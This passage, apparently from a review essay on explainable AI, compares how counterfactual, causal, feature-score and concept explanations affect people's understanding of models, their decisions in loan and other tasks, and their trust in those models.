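The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by 4.6 points, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group. The satisfaction ratings suggest a much bigger difference between the two kinds of explanation. People were less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactual ones, and somewhat less satisfied than with no explanation, though this last difference was not significant. A designer who relied on the ratings might have dropped the causal explanations as worse than nothing, although the accuracy results don't justify doing so.

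The counterfactual's small advantage may come partly from the extra information it contains. It gives the same feature and value as the causal explanation, plus a value on the other side of the limit. A fairer test of the counterfactual form would give the causal group a second case with that value.

The feature in question mattered more than the type of explanation, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.28 and 0.08 respectively. Participants were most accurate when a case depended on gender or a full stomach, which have only two values each, and they improved with practice only on those two. There was no sign that counterfactuals helped more with some features than with others. Advice such as "earn another £10,000" may therefore be harder to learn from than "pay off your credit card", whatever the type of explanation.

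### Deciding with the model's help

Explanations have a weaker record when people make real choices. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports that an AI's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved them further. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) also found no significant gain from explanations of single predictions, and a slight trend toward worse results.

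Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared more types of explanation. They asked 288 people, few of whom had any lending experience, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the others also saw one of four explanations: similar cases, feature scores, rules or a counterfactual. No explanation raised participants' accuracy significantly by the researchers' strict threshold, though counterfactuals came closest.

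Cau and Spano also analysed the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. If the coefficients have their usual meaning, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. This would be valuable, because catching errors is the main reason to keep a loan officer in the process. But Cau and Spano had not planned this comparison, and they emphasise a different result, that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow correct predictions. Another experiment should confirm the effect before a bank relies on it.

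Their participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores, whereas those in the driving experiment preferred counterfactuals to simple causes. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect on behaviour than the explanations did. High confidence made the odds that people would follow the AI about 3.4 times as high.

### Does the best explanation depend on the user?

Suppose a bank's loan officers correctly predict a model's decisions 80% of the time with rationales and 70% with counterfactuals, while applicants score 60% and 50%. Officers do better overall, but rationales work better for both groups, so the bank should give everyone rationales. Matching helps only if the best explanation differs between the groups, for instance if applicants instead score 50% with rationales and 60% with counterfactuals. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here its size is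 (80 − 70) − (50 − 60) = 20 percentage points.

Interactions are hard to detect. With four equal groups, an estimate of this double difference has twice the standard error of a simple comparison between the two explanations, so a study needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a simple difference of the same size. Hase and Bansal had about four tests for each combination of method and data, which would have been far too few to detect an interaction even if they had recruited different types of user.

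In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) ran two much larger experiments. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject than the second. People made an initial prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then made a final prediction. The four types of explanation were two kinds of feature score, similar cases, and counterfactuals.

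Wang and Yin tested whether explanations had three benefits: better understanding of the model, awareness of its uncertainty, and trust that matches its reliability. In the forest task, many of the explanations had none of these benefits. In the reoffending task, scores showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction had more of them than the other types of explanation. The value of an explanation therefore depended on the task, but the experiment doesn't show that it depended on the user, because the tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity and different people did each one. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give foresters and laypeople the same forest task.

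*Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) found that experts and laypeople differed strongly in how well they used charts and written explanations. Lay users preferred the charts but understood them significantly worse than the text. Combining chart and text improved on the chart alone, especially for lay users, and was no harder to use. This is the best evidence here that user type matters, and it favours combining explanations over choosing one for each group. But the charts and texts were different formats for explaining a prediction, so the study doesn't show whether experts and laypeople need different *kinds* of explanation, such as a rationale for one and a counterfactual change for the other.

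Personality has been a weaker guide. In Cau and Spano's study, people with a high "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) were no more accurate with explanations than people with a low one, and found the task no less demanding. The researchers suggest that such differences may shrink as tasks become more complex.

Class concepts are the least tested of the three kinds. Furby (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found no earlier study of whether people who correct a model's concepts make better joint decisions with it. Furby's own experiment has eight lay groups, which differ in the model's accuracy and in whether people see concepts, can correct them and also see a map of important pixels. It has only two expert groups, so it can't show which of these features suits experts best. For *ConEx* (2026), researchers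 asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept with one of five candidates and describe it in a word or two. This tests whether people recognise a concept, but people who recognise stripes may still be unable to predict when the model will answer "zebra".

### The situation matters more than the type of person

The situation clearly affected people's ratings of explanations in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 698 participants read one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of the decision. One explanation listed all the causes, and another was a counterfactual. Two contrasted the decision with a different outcome, one for another person and one for the same person at an earlier time. The last two described someone similar who had received the same decision.

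Overall, people preferred the complete list, although Miller's review might lead one to expect them to prefer short, contrastive explanations. The list came first for trust, usefulness, sufficient detail and understandability. The exception was the refused loan, where people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete list, as did a comparison with a healthier person for a bad medical result.

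This supports matching the explanation to the decision, but people in the same situation still disagreed. In written comments, 14 participants disliked any comparison with other people, while 17 liked a comparison with someone typical or similar.

The comments also show why these rankings are weak evidence of understanding. About a fifth of participants judged explanations by whether they mentioned features the participants already considered important. Someone who believes income matters may like an explanation that mentions income even if the model ignored it. The participants read invented scenarios and never had to predict a model's behavior or use a model, so the study can't show whether the popular explanations were useful.

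### The costs of more explanation

Participants in the study by Ahn and colleagues found it harder to separate important from unimportant information in the two longest explanations, including the complete list, than in the short ones. They still felt that the complete list helped them most to understand the decision. People also rated Hase and Bansal's composite well, so they may accept the extra effort without getting a measurable benefit. It is more certain that longer explanations take more time, as with the long concept lists that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

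More explanation can also make people too trusting. In a study by Lai and Tan, explanations improved the decisions people made with an AI. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* points out that participants tended to accept more of the AI's predictions, both correct and incorrect. Their decisions improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were. If it had been only about as accurate as they were, the same increase in trust would not have helped.

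An irrelevant explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five images and then predicted an image classifier's output for seven new ones. For one group, the five images came with maps that highlighted visually striking areas but contained no information about the classifier. That group predicted the outputs less accurately than people who had seen no explanation. Any screen that shows several explanations carries this risk, because some of them will be irrelevant to the user's question.

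Several explanations of the *same* kind have done better in testing. Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, tested counterfactual examples with non-experts in a loan scenario. Several examples were more intelligible than one, on measures that included satisfaction and a test of understanding. Each new example helps complete the answer to one question, what would have led to a different decision, whereas the four parts of Hase and Bansal's composite answer different questions, and the reader has to keep those answers separate.

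### Explanations on request

One way to address these drawbacks is to show a short explanation first and let users ask for more. The loan officer with a single question would then see only the answer to it at first, with the others still available. Bove found that non-experts understood the reasons for a car-insurance price better when they could explore the feature scores and see them in context. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who helped decide what an AI's explanations contained relied less on its mistakes.

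Showing explanations only on request can also change who benefits from them. Cau and Spano describe two studies of a tool that helps people make music playlists. In the first, users had to open the explanations themselves. The explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need for cognition less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and need for cognition made no difference to how people perceived them. The researchers who ran the studies suspected that the difference appeared in the first because users had to open the explanations.

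Users may also choose badly. Szymanski and her colleagues' results suggest that many lay users, given a choice between a chart and a text, will pick the chart and understand less. Experiments on choice need to test whether this happens, but some only collect opinions. *CafGa*, a tool from 2025, lets people build their own explanations of a language model by grouping words. In its evaluation, other participants saw three explanations, one built by a person and two by programs, and picked the one that seemed most helpful. That may not be the one that would help them predict what the model will do.

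Letting people choose among explanations also helps only those who know what the options mean. An engineer can choose between a rationale and a counterfactual change because she knows what each one leaves out. An applicant like CK may not know that she could ask what would have changed the result, so the designer still has to decide which explanation she sees first.
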